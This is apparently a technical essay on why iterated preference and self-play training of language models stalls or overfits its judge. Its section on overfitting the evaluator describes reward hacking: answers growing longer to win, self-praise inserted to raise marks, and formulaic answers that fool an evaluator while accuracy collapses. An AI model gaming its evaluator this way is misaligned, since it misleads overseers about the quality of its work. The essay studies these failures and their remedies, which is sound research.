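Cycling is most likely when the judge compares answers directly and prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A among answers of similar quality that the policy produces. The loop must also take most of its competing answers from the current policy, replace the reference model every round, and run long enough to complete a cycle. A judge whose scores change between rounds can cause cycling too, even if its scores are consistent within each round.

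To detect cycling, a developer should first test the judge. The developer can collect answers to a few hundred prompts from all checkpoints, sort them into styles, and have a frozen copy of the judge compare each pair of styles at least 400 times, showing the answers in both orders. The margin of error is then about five percentage points, so a ring in which each style beats the next 60% of the time would stand out from noise. The developer can then plot each style's share of the policy's answers by round. If the policy is cycling, the styles will take the lead in the order that the judge's ring predicts, and the first will return after the last.

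## Stalling when comparisons stop carrying information

A policy can stop improving because its judge's verdicts no longer separate better answers from worse ones. This is called *disengagement*, and it differs from cycling, in which the policy still responds to its judge. In *Learning lessons from the common cold* (2002), Cartlidge and Bullock trace disengagement to opponents that are all too easy or all too hard to beat.

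Cartlidge later made the definition stricter. Under *full disengagement*, selection can't distinguish between individuals, whichever current opponents they meet. The disengagement is *contingent* if they tied only because of the opponents they drew, and other current opponents would have separated them. Noisy contests don't help a disengaged population, because the resulting score differences are random.

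A stalled preference loop can have three causes:

- *Ties*: all answers to a prompt get the same score, so the prompt yields no preference pair.
- *Noise*: the scores differ and pairs form, but a second reading would rank the answers differently.
- *A ceiling*: no better answer exists, so there is nothing left to learn.

Noisy judgments are easy to confuse with a ceiling, where all the answers are equally good, because a judge that has to rank equally good answers can only do so at random. A ceiling also may not last. Cartlidge points out that once every sorting network sorts every list, all test lists are equally useless, so the lists drift and may become easier, which can let flawed networks survive.

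To measure noise, suppose that the mark from one reading is $s = q + e$, where $q$ is the average mark the judge would give that answer over many readings and $e$ is the error of this one. Across the answers to one prompt, the reliable share of the variation is

$$\rho = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(q)}{\operatorname{Var}(q) + \operatorname{Var}(e)}$$

This is also the expected correlation between two independent readings of the same answers. If $\rho$ is close to 1, the judge would produce nearly the same ranking again, and if it is close to 0, the ranking is noise.

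### How quickly ties take over

Suppose that a checker passes or fails each answer, and that each answer to a prompt passes with probability $p$, independently of the others. The chance that eight answers all get the same result is

$$p^8 + (1-p)^8$$

| Chance that one answer passes | All eight tie | Prompts that yield a pair, out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8% | 9,922 |
| 0.9 | 43.0% | 5,695 |
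| 0.99 | 92.3% | 773 |

The figures are the same for hard prompts with pass rates of 0.1 and 0.01. At a pass rate of 0.99, the policy would have to generate 69 answers per prompt for an even chance of at least one failure. The average pass rate doesn't show how many prompts produce ties. If half the prompts have a pass rate of 0.99 and the other half 0.01, the average is 0.5, which looks healthy, but 92% of prompts still produce ties.

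Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a similar problem in *Where Do Test-Time Scaling and Training Fall Short in Individual Stance Prediction?* They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to predict which position a Hacker News user would take in a discussion, given the user's earlier comments. They used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that compares each answer's reward with the average of its group. When all eight answers in a group earn the same reward, the comparison provides no information about which to reinforce.

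Only 44.0% of groups had unequal rewards in the first 50 training steps, and 40.3% in the last 50. Accuracy rose from 21.4% to 25.0% by step 150, but had reached only 25.4% by step 300. If the model had a 25% chance of answering each prompt correctly, about 90% of groups would have contained both right and wrong answers. The model must therefore have been almost always right on some prompts and almost always wrong on many others.

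Ties probably don't explain the whole plateau, though. Four in ten groups still had some contrast when progress slowed, nearly the same share as at the start. A person's earlier comments may often not reveal what that person will say next, which would limit progress.

### Rewarding tests that sometimes lose

Ordinary coevolution makes disengagement worse. When most parasites beat every host, the few that lose to some hosts are the only ones that show which hosts are better. But they have the lowest scores, so they leave the fewest offspring, and the population loses its most informative tests.

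Cartlidge and Bullock's remedy is *reduced virulence*, based on the biological observation that a parasite which kills its host too quickly may not get the chance to spread. In their 2002 version, a parasite scored highest when hosts won 25% of their contests against it. They tested this on the numbers game, giving parasites an advantage: each had two strings of bits and could count a one from either. A random parasite therefore averaged 75 ones out of 100, while a random host averaged 50. With ordinary scoring, both populations improved quickly, then disengaged from about generation 75 to generation 450 and fell back to roughly their random averages. With reduced virulence, they stayed engaged and both reached higher levels. Cartlidge and Bullock hand-picked the published runs but describe them as typical.

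Cartlidge's thesis replaces the fixed 25% with an adjustable formula for a parasite's fitness:

$$f(x,\lambda) = \frac{2x}{\lambda} - \frac{x^2}{\lambda^2}, \qquad 0.5 \le \lambda \le 1$$

Here $x$ is the parasite's score divided by the best parasite's score in that generation. Fitness peaks at 1 when $x = \lambda$. Suppose the best parasite wins every contest. With $\lambda = 1$, it also has the highest fitness, as in ordinary coevolution. With $\lambda = 0.75$, its fitness is 0.89, while a parasite that wins three-quarters of its contests has a fitness of 1. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the unbeaten parasite has a fitness of 0.

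Gentler tests produce weaker players when there is no risk of disengagement. Cartlidge showed this by having a single population play against itself, which kept it engaged whatever the value of $\lambda$. Over 30 runs, the players averaged 99.1 ones with $\lambda = 1$, 94.8 with $\lambda = 0.75$ and 75.1 with $\lambda = 0.5$. Harsh tests are therefore better as long as they still separate the candidates.

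Reduced virulence also can't restart a search that has already disengaged. When Cartlidge began runs with the two populations far apart, the time until they re-engaged didn't depend on $\lambda$. This follows from the formula, which gives parasites with equal scores equal fitness. A loop that has stalled on ties needs tests from outside the loop, and even random tests may help. Hosts that evolved against random parasites had about 60 ones, compared with about 50 for disengaged hosts.

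The remedy also worked on a harder problem. Cartlidge evolved sorting networks with 13 inputs and 45 exchanges, running each condition 30 times. Networks facing parasites with $\lambda$ at 0.75 or 0.5 did significantly better than those facing ordinary parasites, especially in small populations. Without a spatial grid, the advantage shrank as populations grew. This would be expected if the benefit came from preventing disengagement, because a large population is more likely to contain some informative tests.

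Since the best $\lambda$ probably changes during a run, Cartlidge also tried a program that counted the different scores in the population and lowered $\lambda$ when there were few. This prevented disengagement in the numbers game in most conditions. But a noisy judge also produces many different scores, so by this measure a language model's training loop could appear to be working even when its rankings are random.

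### Two candidates against the same opponent

Another remedy keeps the tests but changes how the search compares candidates. In *The N-Strikes-Out Algorithm*, Miconi and Channon remove any individual that has lost $N$ times. They first counted losses in direct contests between members of two populations, which caused severe disengagement. Once every member of one population could beat every member of the other, all the losers had the same record.

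They then had two members of the same population face the same opponent in turn and compared their scores. If both lose, the one that loses by less wins the comparison. Each comparison reuses an earlier result, so it usually needs only one new contest.

Both parts of this design are necessary. If the contests had only winners and losers, two losing candidates would tie. If the candidates faced different opponents, one might score better only because its opponent was easier. Preference training has the common opponent, since both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt, but it often lacks graded scores. For example, if a program must pass every test to succeed, one that passes nine of ten and one that passes none both count as failures.

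Jiao, Guo and colleagues (2024) use graded scores for programming problems in *Preference Optimization for Reasoning with Pseudo Feedback*. A model writes the test inputs, and a vote among the policy's own programs determines the expected outputs. In one setting, a program can be the chosen answer if it passes at least half the tests and its pass rate is more than 60 percentage points above the rejected program's. Partial credit matters because the tests contain mistakes, so a correct program may fail some of them.

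The number of tests also mattered. Training with about ten tests per problem raised the share of problems solved on APPS, a programming benchmark, from 15.4% to 17.4%. When Jiao and colleagues cut the number to about five per problem, to match the original human-written tests, the share was 14.8%, below the starting point.

A finer scoring scale doesn't necessarily provide more information. A judge that marks answers out of 100 instead of 5 will produce fewer ties, but if the extra precision is random, answers that would have tied are just ranked at random.

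### What shrinks in the DPO gradient

Even when every prompt yields a pair, the two answers may be so similar that training on them changes little. The gradient of the DPO loss shows why. For one pair, the loss is $-\log \sigma(\hat r)$, where $\hat r$ is $\beta$ times the chosen answer's log-ratio of policy to reference probability, minus the same quantity for the rejected answer. Because $\sigma'(z) = \sigma(z)(1-\sigma(z))$, the derivative of the loss with respect to $\hat r$ is $-(1-\sigma(\hat r))$. The reference model is frozen, so its terms drop out when one differentiates $\hat r$ with respect to $\theta$. By the chain rule,

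$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\beta\, \underbrace{\bigl(1-\sigma(\hat r)\bigr)}_{\text{weight}}\; \underbrace{\bigl[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\bigr]}_{\text{direction}}$$

The weight is one half at the start of each round, when the policy and the reference model are identical. It stays near one half if the answers are so alike that training can't separate them. The update still shrinks, because a change in the model's parameters that makes one answer more probable does the same for its near-copy, so the two gradients almost cancel. If the answers are identical, the gradients cancel completely.

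A smaller gradient isn't always less useful. In a toy model, an answer's log-probability is, up to a constant, a weighted sum of the number of examples it gives and the number of errors it makes. The direction is then the chosen answer's features minus the rejected answer's. If the chosen answer has two examples and no errors, and the rejected one has no examples and three errors, the difference is (2, −3), with a length of about 3.6. If the rejected answer instead has two examples and one error, the difference is (0, −1), which has a length of only 1 but reflects only the error.

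Common optimizers such as Adam also rescale each step by the recent size of the gradients, so shrinking all gradients equally may hardly slow training. Whether the pairs agree on a direction matters more, because a pair with reversed labels pushes the policy the wrong way. If a share $a$ of otherwise similar pairs has correct labels, the average gradient at the start of a round is $2a - 1$ times what it would be with perfect labels. It keeps 80% of its size when 90% of the labels are correct, but only 12% when 56% are.

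### Temporal Self-Rewarding

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, argue that self-rewarding models are held back by a vanishing difference between the chosen and rejected answers they learn from. They repeated Yuan and colleagues' loop with Llama 3.1 8B and had an outside model, GPT-4o-mini, score both sets of answers. Over four rounds, the gap in scores shrank to a ninth of its original size, and the model's internal representations of the chosen and rejected answers became more alike.

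They also prove that the length of the direction is at most a constant times the distance between these representations. The proof assumes that each answer corresponds to one point in the model's internal space and that gradients change smoothly from point to point. This is an idealisation, because text is made of separate words and changing one digit can make a correct answer wrong.

Their method keeps the two answers apart by taking them from different versions of the model. Each round has four steps:

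1. The current model and the initial model each write seven answers to every prompt, and the current model scores all fourteen. Its own best answer is the chosen one. The rejected answer is the initial model's worst, unless the current model's worst scored as low or lower.
2. DPO on these pairs produces a temporary model, which stands in for the next generation.
3. The temporary model writes seven more answers to each prompt, and the current model scores them. If the best of these beats the chosen answer, it takes its place.
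4. DPO on the revised pairs trains the current model, and the temporary model is no longer needed.

Wang and colleagues' method requires two training runs per round, so they compared two rounds of it with four of the ordinary loop. They also tested a version that used old rejected answers but no temporary model. The table shows win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, with GPT-4o as the judge.

| Training runs | Ordinary self-rewarding | Old rejected answers only | Full method |
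|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.96% | 5.96% | 5.96% |
| 1 | 10.99% | 11.61% | |
| 2 | 15.71% | 19.69% | 19.07% |
| 3 | 17.08% | 27.20% | |
| 4 | 19.69% | 29.06% | 29.44% |

Nearly all of the full method's lead of almost ten points comes from the old rejected answers, which act as a small archive. With the same number of training runs, the temporary model adds 0.38 points, or 2.2 when the benchmark corrects for length. Length explains little of the overall lead, which is still about eight points after the correction (27.94% against 19.92%).

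The method works, but the explanation for it may not be right. If the gradient had vanished, the ordinary loop should have stopped improving. It slowed down, but its last round still added 2.6 points, more than the round before. Scores on two other benchmarks, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench, dipped slightly in that round, though the Arena-Hard dip was well within the margin of error.

Noise could account for the same results. Suppose the error in each of the judge's marks has a standard deviation of 0.5. The judge then orders two answers correctly 90% of the time if they truly differ by 0.9 points, but only 56% of the time if they differ by 0.1. The part of the gradient that the pairs share therefore falls about sevenfold, even if no single gradient gets smaller. Old rejected answers would help here too, because an answer from the untrained model is probably worse than the current best, so the label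 is probably right even when the judge can barely tell them apart.

The policy selected the pairs and GPT-4o-mini scored them, so the measured gap would shrink if the answers had become equally good or if the policy's choices had stopped matching GPT-4o-mini's. The gap alone can't show which happened. Greater similarity between the answers is weak evidence for the first explanation, because two answers picked at random also tend to be more alike than a real best and worst.

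Wang and colleagues' other experiments give some support to the noise account. When a separate 13-billion-parameter judge replaced the model's own judgement, both methods improved significantly, so the quality of the labels had been limiting them. But old rejected answers still helped when the better judge was used, which suggests that noise is only part of the explanation.

The benefit also varied widely between models. Qwen2.5-7B reached 35.90% with the full method and 18.14% with the ordinary loop, while Llama 3.1 70B reached 33.66% and 32.91%. For the smallest model, with 3 billion parameters, the win rate rose from 3.42% to 8.20%, but the length-corrected figures were almost equal, at 3.37% and 3.41%. A larger model may gain less because it judges its own answers better, although Wang and colleagues didn't test this.

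A direct test would be to have a more accurate judge relabel the pairs from the ordinary loop's last round, then train on them. If the model started improving again, the original labels were the problem; otherwise, the answers were too similar to teach it much.

### Running out of useful problems

Jiao and colleagues note that repeated DPO also tends to level off when people supply the labels. Errors in self-made labels therefore can't be the only cause. They suggest two reasons for the plateau in their own experiments.

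One explanation for stalling is that the self-generated feedback stops improving. In one programming experiment, 62.7% of the self-generated tests were correct in the first round and 66.8% in the second, but the third round brought no further gain. Tests based on GPT-4o's solutions were correct 82.4% of the time.

Training can also stall because too few problems are at the right level. As the policy improves, it answers more of the training problems correctly on every attempt, while it still never solves the hardest ones. Neither kind produces a pair with one right and one wrong answer. Jiao and colleagues therefore gave Llama 3.1 8B about 160,000 new mathematics problems in each round, using the majority answer among its own samples as the label. For a second model, Mathstral 7B, they reused the same problems in every round.

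| Accuracy on competition mathematics (MATH) | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, new problems each round | 55.0% | 55.9% | 56.6% | 57.0% | 57.4% | 57.8% |
| Mathstral 7B, the same problems | 66.7% | 67.8% | 68.6% | 68.2% | | |

Llama, which received new problems, improved in all five rounds, while Mathstral levelled off after two. This fits the idea that fresh problems prevent ties, but the comparison isn't controlled. The models and problem sets differ, and Llama started lower, so it had more room to improve. Llama's gains also shrank from 0.9 points to 0.4, and the decline that marks Mathstral's plateau is only 0.4 points. A fair test would train two copies of the same model, one on new problems and the other on the old ones.

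### Problem-writers that aim for the middle

A supply of new problems eventually runs out unless a model writes them. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2025) turns one base model into a Challenger that writes problems and a Solver that answers them. The two take turns training with GRPO, each while the other is frozen. They use no human-written problems or answers. The Solver answers each problem several times, and its most common answer becomes the label.

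If $\hat p$ is the share of the Solver's answers that agree with the most common one, the main part of the Challenger's reward is

$$r = 1 - 2\left|\hat p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right|$$

The Challenger's reward is highest when half the answers agree and zero when all of them do. The Challenger also loses reward for repeating itself and must follow a set format. The Solver then trains on a filtered set of the new problems.

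In *R-Zero*'s tests, the average mathematics score of Qwen3-4B-Base rose by 6.49 points over three rounds. The skills partly carried over to general reasoning, where Huang and colleagues' project page for *R-Zero* reports gains of 3.81 points for an 8-billion-parameter model and 3.65 for one with 3 billion. But the accuracy of the labels, measured against a strong outside model, fell from 79% in the first round to 63% in the third, according to VentureBeat's *Forget data labeling*. Huang told VentureBeat that this was a fundamental problem for self-evolving systems.

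R-Zero's reward closely resembles reduced virulence with $\lambda = 0.5$. If every attempt at the hardest problem in a batch fails, then $x$ for each problem is the share of attempts at it that fail. For R-Zero, a failure is an answer that disagrees with the majority.

| Share of attempts that fail | Virulence, $\lambda = 1$ | Virulence, $\lambda = 0.75$ | Virulence, $\lambda = 0.5$ | R-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
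| 25% | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 75% | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.36 | 0.20 |

The two rules differ more when all the problems are easy. Reduced virulence scores each parasite (here, a problem) relative to the best one, so if only 20% of attempts at the hardest problem fail, a $\lambda$ of 0.5 favours problems on which 10% fail. R-Zero still favours problems on which the Solver's answers split evenly, which pushes the Challenger towards harder problems.

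A more serious difference is that Cartlidge's contests had true results, whereas R-Zero measures only agreement. A problem looks easy if the Solver always gives the same wrong answer, and a badly worded problem with two plausible answers looks ideal. R-Zero avoids ties by selecting problems of middling difficulty, but its labels are noisiest on those problems. Suppose the Solver answers nine times and all its wrong answers are the same. The majority answer is right 99.9% of the time if each answer has a 90% chance of being correct, but only 73% of the time if the chance is 60%, and half the time if it is 50%.

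*SPELL* rewards its questioner similarly but also checks answers by rule. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), one model proposes the coding tasks it can learn the most from and then solves them. Running the code checks answers more reliably than a vote, but it works only for tasks a program can check.

Several systems from 2026 change R-Zero's reward. *Beyond Uncertainty* (2026) uses several variants of the Solver and also rewards problems on which they disagree. This can expose a confident mistake if the variants make different mistakes, but not if they all make the same one. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026), which applies the approach to questions about images, argues that uncertainty shows only how confused the Solver is, not whether a problem would teach it to use its tools better.

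*J-Zero* (2026) returns to high virulence. Its Challenger earns one minus the average mark that a judge gives the Solver's answers, so the most rewarding problems are those the Solver answers worst. Penalties discourage repetition and malformed problems, and the Solver trains on only a selection of the remaining problems. Cartlidge's results suggest that such a loop could disengage, but Miconi and Channon's suggest that it might not, because some poor answers will still score better than others if the judge grades finely enough. This helps only if the differences in marks reflect real differences in quality, and the judge in *J-Zero* also changes during training.

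Rewarding a model for writing useful problems doesn't guarantee that it will write them. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) cites research attributing the plateau of long self-play runs to problem-writers that learned to exploit their reward. It also argues that once a model has learned what it can from its data, further training works like self-distillation, in which a model learns to reproduce its own output. Performance on the training task may then look stable while the policy keeps changing.

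### Finding the cause of a stall

Training is likely to stall when the policy improves but its prompts don't get harder, when the judge's scores are coarse, or when the answers differ in quality by less than the judge's typical error. If the training loop also generates its own problems, it is also likely to stall when either the problem generator or the solver learns much faster than the other.

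To detect a stall early, a developer can set aside 500 prompts from the same source as the training prompts. After each round, the policy writes eight answers to each prompt, and the judge scores every answer twice in separate readings, for 8,000 scores. The developer then records the share of prompts on which all eight answers tie in the first reading, and the correlation between the two readings after subtracting each prompt's average score. With this many answers, a correlation of 0.1 is clearly distinguishable from zero. A rising share of ties or a falling correlation is a warning that the training signal is running out, and it can appear while benchmark scores are still rising.

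If progress has already stopped, the developer can start several short training runs from the same checkpoint, changing one thing in each:

| Cause | Ties | Correlation between readings | Harder prompts | A more accurate judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ties because the prompts are too easy | Many | Little variation to measure | Restore progress | Makes little difference |
| Noise | Few | Near zero | May help, if they spread the answers out | Restores progress |
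| A ceiling | Few or many | Often near zero | Don't help | Doesn't help |

One run should use fresh prompts of the same difficulty to check whether the policy has learned all it can from the old ones. If the ties come from prompts that are too hard, easier prompts should restore progress instead.

A ceiling is the hardest cause to confirm, because a policy may also stall when better answers exist but it never writes them. To check, the developer can collect answers to the same prompts from people or a stronger model and have an outside judge compare them with the policy's. If the judge reliably prefers the collected answers, the policy hasn't reached a ceiling, and its training needs better examples or more exploration.

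## Overfitting the evaluator

A stalled loop is fairly easy to notice, because the judge's marks stop improving. It is harder to notice when the marks keep rising while the answers get worse. Rising marks can mean any of the following:

- *Honest improvement on a narrow task*: the policy gets better at the task it trains on, any competent judge of that task would agree, and its other abilities stay about the same.
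- *Overspecialisation*: the policy improves only at what the current tests reward, while its untested abilities suffer.
- *Opportunism*: the policy finds a trivial answer that exploits a weakness in the tests, and scores well without doing the task.

In *A comparison of evolutionary and coevolutionary search*, Pagie and Mitchell describe a simple case of opportunism. The task is to decide whether a string of 149 bits contains more ones or more zeros. The first programs to evolve typically give the same answer for every string and are right about half the time.

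Opportunism can occur even when all of the evaluator's verdicts are correct. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) gave a language model school mathematics problems with the right answers, and rewarded it whenever its final answer was right. At test time they supplied a random answer instead, and the model often produced reasoning to justify it. None of the training problems had come with a wrong answer.

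### One skill rises while another decays

The compare-on-one numbers game shows how overspecialisation develops. Suppose all three current tests are largest on their first coordinate, so only that coordinate counts. The candidate starts at (5, 5). In each round it produces two copies, one that gains 2 on the first coordinate and loses 1 on the second, and one that loses 1 on the first and gains 2 on the second. The copy that passes more tests becomes the next candidate. The tests gain 2 on their first coordinate every round.

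| Round | Candidate | First coordinates of the tests | Copy that gains on the first | Copy that gains on the second | Candidate's smaller coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (5, 5) | 4, 6, 8 | (7, 4) passes 2 | (4, 7) passes 1 | 5 |
| 1 | (7, 4) | 6, 8, 10 | (9, 3) passes 2 | (6, 6) passes 1 | 4 |
| 2 | (9, 3) | 8, 10, 12 | (11, 2) passes 2 | (8, 5) passes 1 | 3 |
| 3 | (11, 2) | 10, 12, 14 | (13, 1) passes 2 | (10, 4) passes 1 | 2 |
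| 4 | (13, 1) | 12, 14, 16 | (15, 0) passes 2 | (12, 3) passes 1 | 1 |
| 5 | (15, 0) | 14, 16, 18 | | | 0 |

Each new candidate passes more of the current tests than its parent, but over the run the weakest skill falls from 5 to 0. An archive of earlier tests wouldn't reveal the loss, because they all measure the same skill and the final candidate passes every test from the first four rounds. A single test such as (1, 5) would reveal it, since the original candidate passes and the final one fails.

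De Jong and Pollack deliberately made such trade-offs common. In their hardest version, with five coordinates, 86% of the mutations that raised one coordinate lowered another, usually by more. Training one skill in a language model can also damage another, though skills don't trade off at a fixed rate.

### Why quality rises before it falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied this pattern in language models in 2022. They used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller "proxy" reward models on its preferences. They could then optimise a policy against a proxy and check the results against the gold model. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that optimising a fixed proxy almost always raises the proxy's score, but true quality improves only for a while and then often declines. Larger proxies and more training data reduce this *overoptimisation*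 but don't eliminate it.

Quality rises at first because the judge is right about most ordinary answers, so selection favours good ones. As selection gets stronger, more of the highest-scoring answers are ones the judge has overrated.

In this invented example, the quality of ordinary answers follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the judge measures it exactly. But one answer in 1,000 fools the judge. Its true quality is −2, and the judge gives it 6. In each round, the policy writes four answers to a prompt, and training makes it reproduce the winners in the proportions in which they won. After $k$ rounds, this is the same as picking the best of $4^k$ answers from the original policy, so the share of answers that fool the judge is

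$$1 - 0.999^{\,4^k}$$

| Round | Answers that fool the judge | Average mark | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 1 | 0.4% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1.6% | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 6.2% | 2.6 | 2.1 |
| 4 | 22.6% | 3.5 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 64.1% | 5.0 | −0.1 |
| 6 | 98.3% | 6.0 | −1.9 |

An experiment that stopped after three rounds, as many do, would show steady progress. Checking the judge beforehand wouldn't help much, because it judges 99.9% of the original policy's answers correctly. Real training doesn't reproduce the winners this closely, so the decline would probably take longer.

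### Retraining the reward model

If the policy drifts towards answers that the reward model scores wrongly, developers can collect new labels on those answers and retrain the reward model. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested this over four rounds. In each round, the latest policy generated two answers to each of 1,000 prompts, and a 7-billion-parameter gold model labelled the better one in place of a person. A new reward model was trained on these labels, and the policy was then trained against it. The policy had only 410 million parameters, and the reward models had 70 or 160 million.

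Retraining the reward model helped a great deal. With the first reward model, the policy's gold score dropped below zero once its KL divergence from the starting model passed about 200. By the fourth round, scores stayed positive even at large divergences, as long as the policy restarted from the original model each round. But the gains shrank after three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after four.

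Pooling the labels from all rounds worked best, but most of the benefit seems to come from having more data rather than from keeping an archive. The pooled data set was larger, and when Wolf and colleagues mixed old and new labels while holding the total number constant, the mixture did only slightly better than the newest labels alone.

Restarting the policy from the original model in every round was also the most reliable choice. Policies that continued from the previous round couldn't recover once they had overoptimised, and their average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. Starting from a blend of old and new weights gave steady improvement on average, but didn't rescue the worst runs. Self-generated loops may have the same problem because they usually continue from the latest policy. They also lack the gold model, whose fresh and correct labels improved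 each new reward model.

### Length, agreement and self-praise

Writing longer answers is the most familiar way to exploit a judge. In Yuan and colleagues' self-rewarding loop, answers more than doubled in length while the judge changed with the policy. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *AIPO* that length also grows when the judge is frozen, using the existing reward model PairRM.

In one experiment, Mistral 7B was first trained for one round on answers written by other models. Its own answers on AlpacaEval 2.0 then averaged 1,623 characters. When it was trained on its own answers to the same prompts, with the same judge, the average was 2,198. Its win rate was 25.2%, compared with 16.4% for training on other models' answers, but correcting for length narrowed the gap to 23.7% against 20.8%. Longer answers therefore probably account for much of the apparent gain. Further rounds raised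 scores but made the length problem worse.

Shen and colleagues suspect that the cause is the similarity between a policy's own answers to a prompt, which averages 0.86, against 0.64 for answers from different models. PairRM then has trouble ranking the answers, and the DPO loss may push too hard to separate near-identical texts. A simpler explanation may be that when two answers hardly differ in quality, even a slight bias towards length can decide the ranking.

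Their remedy changes the DPO loss. Let $s_\theta$ be the log of the chosen answer's probability divided by the rejected answer's under the policy, and $s_{\text{ref}}$ the same quantity under the reference model. The new loss for one pair is

$$-\log \sigma\bigl(\beta\,(s_\theta - (1+\alpha)\,s_{\text{ref}})\bigr)$$

plus a term that keeps the chosen answer probable. Setting $\alpha = 0$ gives ordinary DPO. A positive $\alpha$ gives more weight to pairs on which the reference model and the judge agree. Suppose $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.1$. At the start of a round, a pair has a weight of 0.73 if the reference model's log-probability for the chosen answer is 20 higher than for the rejected one, and 0.27 if it is 20 lower. DPO would give both pairs a weight of 0.5. Since long answers usually have lower log-probabilities, the change also acts as a partial penalty on length.

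With Llama 3 8B, the full method reached a length-corrected win rate of 46.2%, compared with 38.8% for self-play preference optimization (SPPO), and its answers were slightly shorter. With Mistral 7B, it led by only about one point and its answers were longer than SPPO's, so the remedy doesn't reliably shorten answers.

Rentschler and Roberts provide the clearest evidence of scores rising while quality falls. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on school mathematics without an answer key. The reward was the log probability that an evaluator would answer "yes" to "Is the answer correct?" The evaluator was the policy itself with its current weights, so it changed throughout training. Accuracy rose from about 30% to more than 90%, nearly matching that of a model trained with the true answers.

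When the researchers continued training far beyond this point, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The solutions became formulaic, repeating the final answer or declaring it the only logical conclusion, which was enough to get a "yes" from the evaluator. This can happen even when the evaluator doesn't change during training. In shorter runs, accuracy also peaked and then declined with two of the frozen evaluators, SmolLM3 and Gemma 3.

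Rentschler and Roberts prevented the collapse by including the correct answer in the evaluator's prompt for a small fraction of the problems. Accuracy stayed stable when they did this for 10% of problems, and was only slightly lower at 1%.

Giving the evaluator the correct answer on just 1% of problems can be enough to discourage exploitation. Suppose an honest solution gets a "yes" with probability 0.95, and one that exploits the evaluator gets a "yes" with probability 0.99, or 0.001 if the evaluator has the correct answer. In log probability, exploitation gains about 0.04 when the evaluator lacks the answer and loses almost 7 when it has it. At 1%, exploitation loses about 0.03 on average, so training discourages it.

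This calculation holds only if training preserves the size of each difference between marks, as Rentschler and Roberts' method does. Standard GRPO divides rewards by their spread within each group, and DPO ignores how far apart two marks are. With either method, the 99% of problems without a known answer could outweigh the 1% with one. A preference loop may therefore need a much larger share of verified answers.

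In *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen team trained models to predict what a computer terminal, phone or website would show after a given action. A language-model judge scored each prediction from 1 to 5 on format, factuality, consistency, realism and quality. The policy being trained learned to praise its own work, inserting remarks that an operation had succeeded with every field filled in correctly. It also began to repeat key terms from the judge's instructions. The judge was presumably frozen, since the team does not describe retraining it.

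The team responded with three measures. Rule-based programs that check predictions supplied a tenth of the combined reward. The judge required an exact match wherever the correct output was predictable, and it received only the prediction, not the reasoning behind it. Self-praise did occur, but the team doesn't report how often or how much each measure reduced it, so the severity of the exploit is unknown.

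| Experiment | Judge | Did the judge change? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | The policy itself | Yes | Answers grew longer |
| Shen and colleagues | PairRM | No | Answers grew longer |
| Rentschler and Roberts, long run | The policy itself | Yes | Reward rose while accuracy collapsed |
| Rentschler and Roberts, two other evaluators | SmolLM3 or Gemma 3 | No | Accuracy peaked, then declined |
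| *Qwen-AgentWorld* | A language model | Apparently not | Self-praise raised marks |

### Choosing tests that separate candidates

Coevolution researchers have mainly tried to prevent overspecialisation by improving how they select tests. De Jong and Pollack reward a test for the differences it reveals between candidates.

In the first round of the numbers game above, the candidate is (5, 5) and its copies are (7, 4) and (4, 7). All three fail the test (8, 3), so a scheme that rewards tests for being hard would give that test the highest score, even though it doesn't show which candidate is better. Only (7, 4) fails the test (1, 5), so the same scheme would probably discard it, although it is the test that exposes the lost skill. De Jong and Pollack's rule ranks (1, 5) above (8, 3) because (1, 5) separates two pairs of candidates and (8, 3) separates none.

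In their algorithm, DELPHI, a new candidate replaces an old one only if it does at least as well on every test and better on at least one. A new test replaces its parent only if it makes every distinction the parent made and at least one more. In the hard version with five coordinates, averaged over 100 runs, only methods with this rule for tests kept improving on all coordinates. Other versions also rewarded tests for making distinctions, but they lost some of their varied tests and overspecialised.

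This remedy should work for choosing prompts, as long as the verdicts are reliable, but it is risky for choosing criteria or judges. A judge that favours confident wording consistently separates confident answers from plain ones, so a search for informative tests would keep that judge.

### Keeping criteria separate

A total score can hide a serious weakness. Suppose one answer gets a 5 for format, consistency, realism and quality but a 1 for factuality, while another gets a 4 for everything. The first has the higher average, 4.2 against 4.0, so it would become the chosen answer even if its facts are wrong.

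Rentschler and Roberts saw something similar when they added two rewards together, one for matching the known answer and one for staying faithful to a supplied text. Accuracy on a separate test of faithfulness rose to 70.4%, from 61.8% with training on known answers alone, but average accuracy across eight reading tests fell from 62.1% to 57.0%. Most of that decline came from one test, DROP, where accuracy fell from 50.7% to 24.2%, below the untrained model's 33.3%.

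The strict alternative is Pareto dominance, which DELPHI requires before it replaces a candidate. With many criteria, one answer almost never dominates another. If two candidates each pass any given test with probability one half, independently of each other and of the other tests, the chance that either dominates the other over $n$ tests is

$$2\left[\left(\tfrac{3}{4}\right)^n - \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^n\right]$$

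This probability is 41% for five tests, 0.6% for 20, and about one in a million for 50. With that many tests, selection would have almost no basis for choosing between candidates.

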